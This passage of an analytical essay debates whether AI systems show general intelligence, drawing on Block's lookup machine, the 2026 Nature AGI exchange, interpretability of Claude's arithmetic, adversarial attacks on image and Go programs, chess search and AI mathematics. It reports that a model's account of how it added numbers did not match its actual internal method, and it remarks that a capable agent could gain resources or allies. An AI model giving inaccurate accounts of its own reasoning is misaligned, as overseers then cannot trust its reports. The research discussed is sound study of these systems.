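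The second premise is easy to support for narrow abilities. Flight evolved separately in several lineages, with different kinds of wing, and chess programs beat grandmasters using a kind of search no human could carry out. But the argument requires a non-human process that gives a system *broad* competence, and until recently there were no candidates. No definition can settle whether such a process exists, because that is a question of fact.

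### A machine that looks up its answers

Maudlin's objection relies on a thought experiment that Ned Block worked out in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Two people could type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. In the thought experiment, a large and clever team goes through all of these conversations and records on tape those in which the second speaker always responds sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth, and so on.

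The machine will respond sensibly to whatever the judge types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. The man plays brilliantly without understanding chess. In both cases, the intelligence behind the performance is someone else's. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

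Nobody could build this machine. If there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, the tape has to hold about 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that this does not matter, because defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly is a claim about a concept, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it.

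The counterexample rules out only one kind of process, though people sometimes read more into it. Block himself insists that it does not rule out every process unlike ours. He imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them, enjoy their films and publish in their journals, and only later discover that their minds work very differently. To decide then that Martians are not intelligent would be "crude human chauvinism". He suggests that the lookup machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but admits that he cannot say much more about it. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects even the limited conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows its lack of intelligence. Neither view requires intelligence to be human in kind.

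So the first premise needs a small amendment. Achieving goals across many environments is intelligence as long as the system works out what to do rather than merely replaying solutions somebody else stored. This excludes Block's machine and Jones but includes the Martians.

Applying the thought experiment to language models, Maudlin concludes that an unintelligent system can give mostly good outputs without being larger than the universe. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. The size of the table supports the opposite conclusion. Because no complete table could exist, a program of ordinary size that responds well to a wide range of unforeseen questions must be working out many of the answers. It may still be reciting others, which is why it matters so much whether a test question was in the training data.

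His other point, about evidence, is better. Shoppers can recognize fruit at a glance, but they would look harder if they knew that someone had been making convincing imitations. Similarly, a good conversation is strong evidence of intelligence in a human partly because we already know a lot about humans. The same conversation is weaker evidence of intelligence in a computer. That gives us a reason to ask for more varied tests or to look inside the machine, but no reason to assume that the result will be negative.

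### The argument in *Nature*

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by Chen, Belkin and colleagues in *Nature* (February 2026), argues that current language models are already AGI by reasonable standards. The four researchers, who work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science, start from a common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They accept that no test draws an exact line. They argue that we recognise general intelligence in other people from conversation and problem solving, without looking inside their heads, and that we should judge machines in the same way.

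Chen and colleagues arranged the evidence in three tiers, as Johnson describes. The first, the level of a Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert level, which includes gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is superhuman and requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They held that leading models had reached the first two tiers. They did not require the third, because hardly any human reaches it and we still regard other people as generally intelligent.

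Chen and colleagues spend much of their comment arguing that intelligence does not require certain human qualities. A general intelligence need not be perfect, master every task or share the brain's architecture. They argue that it does not need a body either, since the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was not thought less intelligent for it. It also does not have to set its own goals. They compare a language model to an Oracle of Delphi that answers correctly but only when asked. False statements do not disqualify a model either, since people also have false memories and assert them with confidence.

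These points make a good case against requiring a human process, but some are too simple as answers to other objections. Chen and colleagues dismiss the objection that models need vast amounts of data by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. The two players are equally skilled, but by Chollet's measure the slower learner is less intelligent. The appropriate measure depends on whether one wants to know what a system can do now or how well it would learn something new.

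Philosophers in the Daily Nous discussion found other gaps. Will Conner suggested that general intelligence may require a system to form new goals in response to new situations. If so, the comparison with an oracle does not answer the objection. Daniel Story pointed out that the comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then treats the demand for bodily skills as bias in favour of humans. Chen and colleagues could avoid this inconsistency by limiting their claim to tasks that a system can do through text, but that would make the claim less striking. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the comment, notes a related slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The slip matters because many definitions of AGI require a standard of performance that general intelligence as such does not.

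### The reply

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus set out the opposing view in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* and in an earlier, shorter reply in *Nature*. They accept that language models often produce the same outputs as people. But they argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour, so behaviour on a test reveals little about judgement, correction of errors or performance in new conditions. In a classic experiment from 1964, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and went on to sort pictures they had never seen. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly about anything else. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which medical AI models kept giving correct answers when the researchers removed information essential to the question, and became unstable when conditions changed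 slightly.

A medical model that answers correctly without the essential information must be using something else, such as a regularity in how examiners write questions. A hospital can therefore learn very little from its score about how the model will do with patients. Any test samples only a small part of the situations a system will meet, and its performance in the rest depends on how it reaches its answers. We know from long experience roughly what else a person who has passed a medical examination can do, but we have no such experience with a machine that reaches the same answers differently.

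This is a strong argument for caution about test scores, but it does not show that a general intelligence must think like a human. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that the processes in current models lack flexibility, reliability and the ability to carry skills over to new situations. These qualities concern what a system does, so a process unlike ours could in principle have them. If one did, the objection would no longer apply.

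Later results in 2026 made part of that claim outdated. The reply described AI's successes in mathematics as correct proofs for isolated open problems, some unsolved mainly because they were obscure. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists much larger results. AI systems proved that solutions to a forced version of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in a finite time. They also produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many with computer-checkable proofs. This work can still be described as recombining known techniques, but so can most human proofs, and the description no longer implies a limit on how hard a problem AI can solve.

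The reply also said that models struggle with reasoning over long tasks. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI translated the 500,000 lines of code in Bun, a software project, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. AI also found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system without human help. GPT-6 Astra played the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 efficiently, which is evidence against the claim that models cannot handle novelty, though only in that narrow setting.

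Other parts of the reply still stand, because none of these results shows that a model has lasting goals of its own or can detect when the evidence is too thin for a verdict. The economic claims are harder to judge. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, which nobody can check yet. They also say that the best systems can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, but they rely on studies from 2023, which are too old to provide much evidence about the agents of late 2026.

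Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, argues that we should expect human and machine thought to differ because brains compute far more than people can communicate. Speech and writing are slow, so people have to compress what they know into abstractions and rely on the listener's understanding for the rest. A word such as "debt" or "betrayal" quickly conveys what would take much longer to spell out. Computers can copy entire collections of data to one another, so they don't need to compress knowledge in this way. If abstraction allows people to deal with new situations, a machine that never had to form abstractions might match them on familiar tasks but fail on unfamiliar ones.

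Lawrence's argument persuasively explains why human thought takes the form it does. It would show that general intelligence must take the same form only if nothing but slow communication led to abstraction, which seems unlikely. A language model trains on much more text than it could store word for word, so it too gains from finding patterns that cover many cases. Researchers can now partly check whether models form such abstractions.

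### How a language model adds

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced some of the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a substitute model to imitate it using 30 million "features", many of which respond to a single recognisable concept. They could then map how these features influenced one another in producing the answer to a given question. They tested the map by suppressing or swapping the features in the original model and checking whether its output changed as predicted.

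One of the questions was 36 + 59. The model worked on it along two paths at once. The first estimated the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The second found only the final digit, using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two results gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it gave the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens. The researchers traced the answer again within this longer exchange and found the same two paths.

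Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model's description of its arithmetic differs from its method because it learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic directly and developed its own way. Its explanation is therefore familiar, but its process is at least partly unfamiliar. Many people have also memorised the sums of single digits, and people who estimate a total before working it out do something a little like the path the model uses to approximate the answer. People are also sometimes wrong about how they reached an answer.

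The model also reuses this method in places that look nothing like a sum, which matters more for the dispute about generalisation. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the end time of a measurement that began at minute 6, after earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. It was active again in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model used the volume number and the journal's founding date to predict the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This process, which nobody designed and which differs from the school method, therefore carries over to new contexts, which critics doubt such processes can do.

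Other examples look more like human reasoning. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activates features for Texas and then arrives at Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento. At the same time, the model uses a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skips the intermediate step. A single reply can therefore combine the two processes Block distinguishes, working out an answer and echoing one. The model also appears to form abstractions that Lawrence's argument might suggest a machine would lack. It uses the same core features for "small" and "opposite" in English, French and Chinese, and according to Anthropic, the proportion of its features shared between languages is more than twice that of a smaller model.

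These findings all come from one small model, which is now old. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are among the successes. The cases show that such processes exist in a language model, but not how common they are.

### Judging the news

The reply in *Nature* takes its own evidence about process from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), which Quattrociocchi co-wrote. In the first part of the study, six language models used homepage text to judge whether 2,286 English-language news outlets were reliable. The researchers compared the verdicts with those of NewsGuard, an organisation whose staff rate news sites against fixed criteria. The models agreed with NewsGuard on between 85 and 97 per cent of the unreliable outlets. They agreed less often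 on the reliable ones, and two models rated about a third of these unreliable.

The researchers then gave two of the models only the web address. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-4o mini's score dropped only from 0.79 to 0.77 and Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 0.86 to 0.78, so the models could give much the same verdicts without reading the page. Loru and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may rely more on associations from their training than on evaluating content. That inference is reasonable, although a well-informed person could also say something about a famous newspaper's reliability from its name.

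In the second part, 50 people without special expertise and a set of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash both chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. The comparison covered 27 Italian outlets. People and agents both put factual accuracy first. The agents consistently ranked openness about ownership among their top three criteria, whereas people rarely chose it and often put it last. People gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. The agents rejected 77 per cent of the outlets that people considered reliable.

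This is good evidence that people and models weigh different things, but not that the human way is better. The agents' attention to ownership is closer to the practice of professional fact-checkers, and the people's verdicts were not meaningfully related to NewsGuard's. The study also infers the process from outputs, such as keywords and rankings, rather than examining the models' internals as Lindsey and colleagues did. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite it as also showing that people held back when the evidence was uncertain, while models gave confident verdicts. But the main results concern verdicts and criteria, and the procedure required both groups to answer simply "reliable" or "unreliable".

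A system that thinks differently from people can avoid some of their mistakes. A newer experiment, *Label Over Logic?* (2026), asked people and three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rate the logic of comments on news headlines. Some raters were also told whether a human, an AI or the two together had written the comments. This information biased the people's ratings more than the models'.

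### Patterns that people cannot see

Older research on image recognition offers striking evidence that a non-human process can work. Researchers had known for years that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make a program mistake, for example, a dog for a cat. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the programs were responding to genuine patterns that people do not perceive, whereas many had taken the mistakes as proof that the programs had learned nothing real about dogs and cats.

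They defined a feature f as a function that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. The image's correct label, y, is written as +1 or −1. A feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, so that it tends to indicate the right label. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an adversary has made the most damaging small change to each image. A feature can be useful without being robust, and ordinary training does not distinguish robust from non-robust features, because it rewards anything that improves accuracy.

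To test whether such fragile features carry information, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly until an existing program assigned it to a different class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the images looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats. The researchers trained a new program on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs from a standard set with ten classes, where guessing would score 10 per cent. The program scored 63.3 per cent when the wrong labels had been chosen at random, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training.

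In a second, even more convincing version, every image of one class received the same wrong label, so all dogs were labelled as cats. A program that learned the visible shapes would call real dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. Yet the program scored 43.7 per cent on unaltered photographs, so it must have learned something from the invisible changes that also applied to those photographs.

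Later work suggested that these patterns are not wholly alien to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the labels a machine would give to deceptive images, and did much better than chance on most of them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some fragile features are closely linked to ones that people recognise. Even so, the programs were successfully using information that people do not normally use.

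Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a program's absurd mistake on an altered photograph is a blind spot, comparable to an optical illusion in people, and does not by itself prove a lack of intelligence. This is correct but incomplete. Their own definition measures generality by the range of environments in which a system succeeds, and some environments contain people who are trying to deceive it. A program that anyone can fool with an invisible change succeeds in fewer environments. It is less general for that reason, not because it sees differently from us, and a different non-human process might avoid the problem.

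## Game search and other problem solving unlike human thought

Board games provide the clearest evidence that a machine can outperform people without thinking like them. Most chess programs examine millions of positions a second. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, searches far less and relies more on learned judgement, so it is somewhat closer to a human player. AI systems have since overtaken people at predicting protein shapes and solving open problems in mathematics, again by methods unlike those people use.

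### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

A chess program treats the game as a tree of possible moves, the replies to each move, the replies to those replies, and so on. The basic rule for choosing a move, minimax, assumes that the opponent always makes the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose the program can play A, B or C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The numbers show how good the resulting positions are for the program.

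| Program's move | Value after each reply | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7, 9 | 5 |
| B | 4, 8, 6 | 4 |
| C | 9, 6, 3 | 3 |

The program chooses A, which guarantees it at least 5. C could lead to a 9, but only if the opponent blunders.

Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. Examining all three replies to A shows that A guarantees the program 5. The first reply to B is worth 4, so the opponent can hold B to 4 or less whatever the other two replies are worth, and the program skips them. The first two replies to C are worth 9 and 6. C could still be better than A, so the program has to examine the third reply too. In all, it examines seven of the nine final positions.

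The saving depends on the order in which the program examines positions. If the reply worth 3 had come first under C, the program would have skipped two more positions and examined only five. If it had started with C, then gone on to B and A, it would have examined all nine. Strong programs therefore put a lot of effort into guessing which moves are best before searching them. According to *Research Re* (2024), a study of game-tree search, pruning can at best reduce the number of positions examined to roughly its square root. With 30 moves available at every turn, a search six moves deep has 729 million final positions, the square root of which is 27,000. A program that orders its moves well can thus look about twice as far ahead in the same time.

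Even so, no program can search from the start of a chess game to the end. A program has to stop some moves ahead and estimate who is winning. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish did this at the time. Its developers had chosen a long list of features, such as the pieces each side has left, how freely they can move and how safe the king is. The program multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results. Because this sum is unreliable in the middle of an exchange of pieces, Stockfish first played out any pending captures and checks.

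Stockfish also used shortcuts that are nearly always safe. One assumes that making some move is better than passing. This is false in the rare positions where every move does damage, so the program included checks meant to detect those positions and search them normally. *Diversifying AI* (2023) attributes some of the blind spots of chess programs to overly aggressive pruning, and notes that human players have developed special tactics to exploit such weaknesses. Fortresses, like the drawn position that Stockfish evaluated as clearly better for White, are especially difficult. Searching further ahead does not help much, because the side with extra pieces still seems to be winning however many moves are played. In one test, the best version of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, failed to solve every fortress even after a million simulated lines of play.

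### How many positions each player examines

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined alpha-beta search with an evaluation function designed by people, as did early versions of Stockfish. According to IBM, Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud and found that they considered only a few dozen positions before choosing a move. The figures for Stockfish and AlphaZero come from Silver and colleagues, who gave each program one minute per move.

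| Player | Positions examined |
|---|---|
| Deep Blue | About 200 million a second |
| Stockfish (2017 test) | 70 million a second, or 4.2 billion per move |
| AlphaZero | 80,000 a second, or 4.8 million per move |
| Human master | A few dozen per move |

These counts do not measure total computation, because AlphaZero did much more computation per position than Stockfish. Silver and colleagues describe its selective search as "arguably a more 'human-like' approach". This description is fair relative to Stockfish, but AlphaZero still examined roughly 100,000 times as many positions per move as a human master does.

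*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) tested whether a chess program plays more like a person when it searches less, using versions of Stockfish that could look only a limited number of moves ahead. These versions covered a wide range of human playing strengths, but their play was not human-like, since they were poor at predicting which moves people of the same strength would make.

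### AlphaZero's guided search

Hand-made rules of thumb for judging positions worked well for chess, but *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that nobody could find good enough ones for Go, so programs had to learn to judge positions. DeepMind's first AlphaGo learned from human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, and AlphaZero extended that method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

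AlphaZero starts with nothing but the rules. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move, which reflects how promising the move looks before any search, and an estimate of the game's result. The program then simulates many lines of play. Each simulation follows the tree down to a new position, which the network evaluates, and the program adds that evaluation to the running average of every move along the way. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

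Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions the move has led to so far, and P is the probability the network gave the move. The search has tried the move n times, and N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the program favours exploration.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried a knight move 30 times and a bishop move 8 times, so N is 38 and its square root is about 6.16.

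| Move | Q | P | n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight move | 0.50 | 0.10 | 30 | 0.50 + 0.10 × 6.16 / 31 = 0.52 |
| Bishop move | 0.40 | 0.40 | 8 | 0.40 + 0.40 × 6.16 / 9 = 0.67 |

The program explores the bishop move next, despite its worse results so far, because the network rated it as promising and the search has hardly tried it. If the bishop move's average stayed at 0.40, the search would return to the knight move after 15 more tries. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

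The network improves by playing against itself. After each game, the training procedure adjusts the network so that its estimates are closer to the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and its move probabilities are closer to how often the search tried each move. The search corrects the network's initial outputs, and the network gradually learns to produce the corrected outputs before any search. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

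Programmers have since combined the two approaches. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern Stockfish keeps its alpha-beta search but evaluates positions with a small neural network. The paper's own chess program, SOLIS, shows that good judgement can replace some of the search. Looking three moves ahead, SOLIS examined at most 40 positions per move, while Stockfish, restricted to the same depth, averaged 137. SOLIS scored 106 points to Stockfish's 94 over 200 games. Stockfish normally looks much further ahead, so the result does not show that SOLIS could match it at full strength.

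### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, yet its network contains many of the concepts that human players use. Tom McGrath and colleagues found this by testing whether those concepts could predict the network's evaluations. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) summarises the results. Early in training, the material on the board explained most of AlphaZero's evaluations. Subtler concepts, such as king safety and piece mobility, became important later. The relative values it gave the pieces settled close to those in chess textbooks. The network also computed many quantities that nobody could interpret.

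The likeness probably comes more from the game itself than from any similarity between AlphaZero and the human mind. A queen is worth more than a knight because of how the pieces move, and any good player has to learn this. AlphaZero also reached the shared ideas by a different path. Human players at first overwhelmingly opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares and tried a wider range of openings over the centuries, whereas AlphaZero began by giving every first move equal weight and then narrowed its choices.

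Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people did not already have. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal space, so that a chess position's place along that direction shows how strongly the concept applies. To check that such directions affect play, they nudged the network's internal state towards known concepts, which could make it solve more puzzles on those themes. They then searched for new concepts and kept only those that another AI could learn from examples and that contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones.

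The researchers tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, which is close to the top of world chess. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

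| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. The evidence is encouraging but limited. The fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle, and no comparison group attempted both sets without studying AlphaZero's lines. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty, so the second set may have been easier.

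The puzzles show how AlphaZero's play differs from people's. In one, the natural move is to bring a bishop straight to a good square, and a grandmaster did so. AlphaZero first sends the bishop further forward to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats it to the same square. The pawn advance leaves a weakness near the enemy king. In one line, AlphaZero later gives up its queen for two lesser pieces, which works only because of that weakness. In another puzzle, AlphaZero advances a pawn in front of its own king, which a grandmaster called "not natural". Schut and colleagues suggest that human players narrow their options with principles such as getting the king to safety early, whereas AlphaZero has no such habits. The grandmasters could follow the reasons for AlphaZero's moves once they saw them, so people could understand this knowledge even though it was new to them.

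### The weakness in Go programs

KataGo, an open-source program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero, plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program only to beat it. This adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, though it loses to human amateurs. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo was allowed ten million simulated lines per move. Training the adversary took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

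In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The adversary wins by letting KataGo build a large ring of stones and then gradually surrounding the ring. KataGo apparently does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring, although a human amateur would notice it. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman Go programs without help from a machine, so it does not depend on a computer's precision.

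Nothing in KataGo's results against ordinary opponents suggested that it could fail to protect a large group of stones. A human champion with the same record could be trusted to protect one, but KataGo judges positions differently. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that strange blind spots in image programs do not prove a lack of intelligence, and the same is true of KataGo's.

Later attempts to repair the weakness have had only partial success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

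- KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary, but further training raised that adversary's win rate from zero to 92 per cent. Another adversary won 56 per cent of games against a version from May 2024, even when that version searched deeply.
- The researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the defender learned to resist them. The final defender could beat the attackers from earlier rounds. A newly trained adversary then won 81 per cent of games against it, using less than 5 per cent as much computing as the defender's training.
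- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer. It reached professional strength but fell for the ring attack as well.

The last result suggests that the type of network does not cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges. The defended programs had encountered many rings by the end, but they seem to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea, which amateurs pick up easily. More search made some attacks less effective but did not remove the weakness.

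### Predicting the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Working out a single shape in the laboratory can take months or years. People cannot work out the shape by thought alone, so there was no human method for a machine to copy.

The version of DeepMind's AlphaFold that John Jumper and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2021 predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. It first collects the sequences of related proteins from many species. If the amino acids at two positions tend to change together across species, they are probably in contact in the folded protein, because a change in one has to offset a change in the other. A neural network combines this evidence with patterns learned from well over 100,000 known structures. It repeatedly refines its estimate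 of how the parts of the chain lie relative to one another, then converts the estimate into coordinates for the atoms. It also gives a confidence score for each part of the structure.

In a blind international test in 2020, many of AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. AlphaFold relies on a human idea, since biologists had been looking for paired changes in proteins for decades, but no person could combine so many weak clues at once. It predicts a protein's final shape without simulating folding, so it does not show how the chain got there. It is also less accurate for proteins with few known relatives, because it has fewer clues. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore credit it only with "some aspects of protein structure prediction".

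### Mathematics in 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics, out of about 4,000 that it had given to one of its models. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) reports that 63 per cent of the 372 are complete solutions and another 27 per cent settle special cases. Each result took on average about three hours of the computing power available to ChatGPT Pro subscribers, which the paper estimates very roughly at $100 to $1,000. That is too little computing power for the kind of exhaustive search that a chess engine relies on.

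The model proved or disproved general statements by argument in most of the 372 results. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by trying one case after another.

We mostly don't know how the model found these arguments, because OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of them. The finished proofs look partly human. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' comments from Proofs and Prompts, Roman Sauer remarks that mathematicians are said to have only a few tricks, which they reuse. One of Sauer's own is to replace a curved space with a certain object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer found it in the AI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called the solutions deeply creative. People also often make progress by reusing a known technique where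 nobody expected it, so the mathematics of 2026 is a weaker example of a nonhuman method than chess.

The Jacobian conjecture, which an AI refuted in July, illustrates the difference between finding a result and understanding it. The conjecture concerns rules, built from polynomials, that send each point of a space to another point. It held that if such a rule never sends two neighbouring points to the same place, however closely one looks, then it never sends any two points to the same place. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report that Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, crediting Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the answer. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the counterexample with proof-checking software the same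 day.

Anyone can check by hand that the counterexample sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls the verification extremely quick but thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could have found the example by brute force. For the rule to qualify, 1,299 separate quantities must all equal zero, while a typical polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

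Tao then explains why the example works. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. But someone who knows roughly which pair was used can identify it exactly from the product. Multiplication can therefore be reversed locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires. The pairs have to be restricted to a set equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why such a set exists. People thus understood most of the result within days, though they had failed for decades to settle the conjecture.

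According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics, on 20 November while working with Anthropic's internal Claude models. djbinder also writes that by early December, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. The closest parallel may be the shock to professional Go players after AlphaGo. The parallel is limited because a theorem needs to be proved only once, while Go players can still compete with one another however strong the machines become.

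### What chess suggests about the limits of intelligence

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use chess to argue that even a vastly superior intelligence would achieve less than many people imagine. They point out that AlphaZero found no secret way to win. It rediscovered openings that people have played for centuries, experts can follow most of its moves, and it still lost 24 of 1,200 games to Stockfish. They expect a superintelligence, like AlphaZero, to do much the same things as people but more effectively. To design a fusion power plant, it would have to run experiments and improve its designs step by step, as human engineers do.

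They also argue that superior skill cannot make up for a large enough disadvantage. AlphaZero's rating on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, is about 3500. They value a pawn at about 200 points, so losing a queen should reduce AlphaZero's effective strength to about 1500. A grandmaster rated 2500 should then win easily. A 1,000-point gap means the stronger player can expect to score more than 99 per cent.

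The estimate of a pawn's worth came from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has since run matches in which Leela Chess Zero starts with fewer pieces than its human opponent. The results suggest that the calculation exaggerates the handicap, at least in fast games. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura only drew a match of very fast games against a version of Leela playing without its queen. In somewhat slower games, Nakamura lost by 14 to 2 when Leela started without a knight and by 9.5 to 4.5 when it started without a rook.

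Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a public contest in which Leela started each game without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best players of fast chess, won by 20 to 14. The method that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use, with a queen counted as nine pawns and a knight as three, would put Leela's strength in this contest at about 2300, but Leela's results corresponded to an international blitz rating of about 2580. Leela often led games into blocked positions, where opponents found it hard to win without giving back some of their extra material.

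Time makes a large difference, however. Most of these games allowed each player three minutes plus a second or so per move, and Kaufman is sure that Leela would do noticeably worse with every extra minute. Some versions of Leela also used networks trained specially for such handicaps, whereas AlphaZero learned from equal games against itself. A grandmaster with several hours to think might well beat either program if the program started without its queen. No skill can overcome a large enough disadvantage, but the disadvantage needed is larger than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders supposed, and it depends on the opponent and the time available.

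Their broader conclusion is harder to draw from chess. The rules of chess fix what each player has and can do, so a better player cannot bring in extra pieces or persuade the opponent to resign. Outside games, a more capable agent may be able to gain resources, find allies or invent new tools, and so overcome an initial disadvantage. Physical limits would still apply, and experiments would still take time. The results in mathematics support part of the argument, since people have been able to follow an AI's discovery. But such work has also settled problems that experts had failed to solve for generations, which counts against another part.

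### Why narrow methods do not add up to generality

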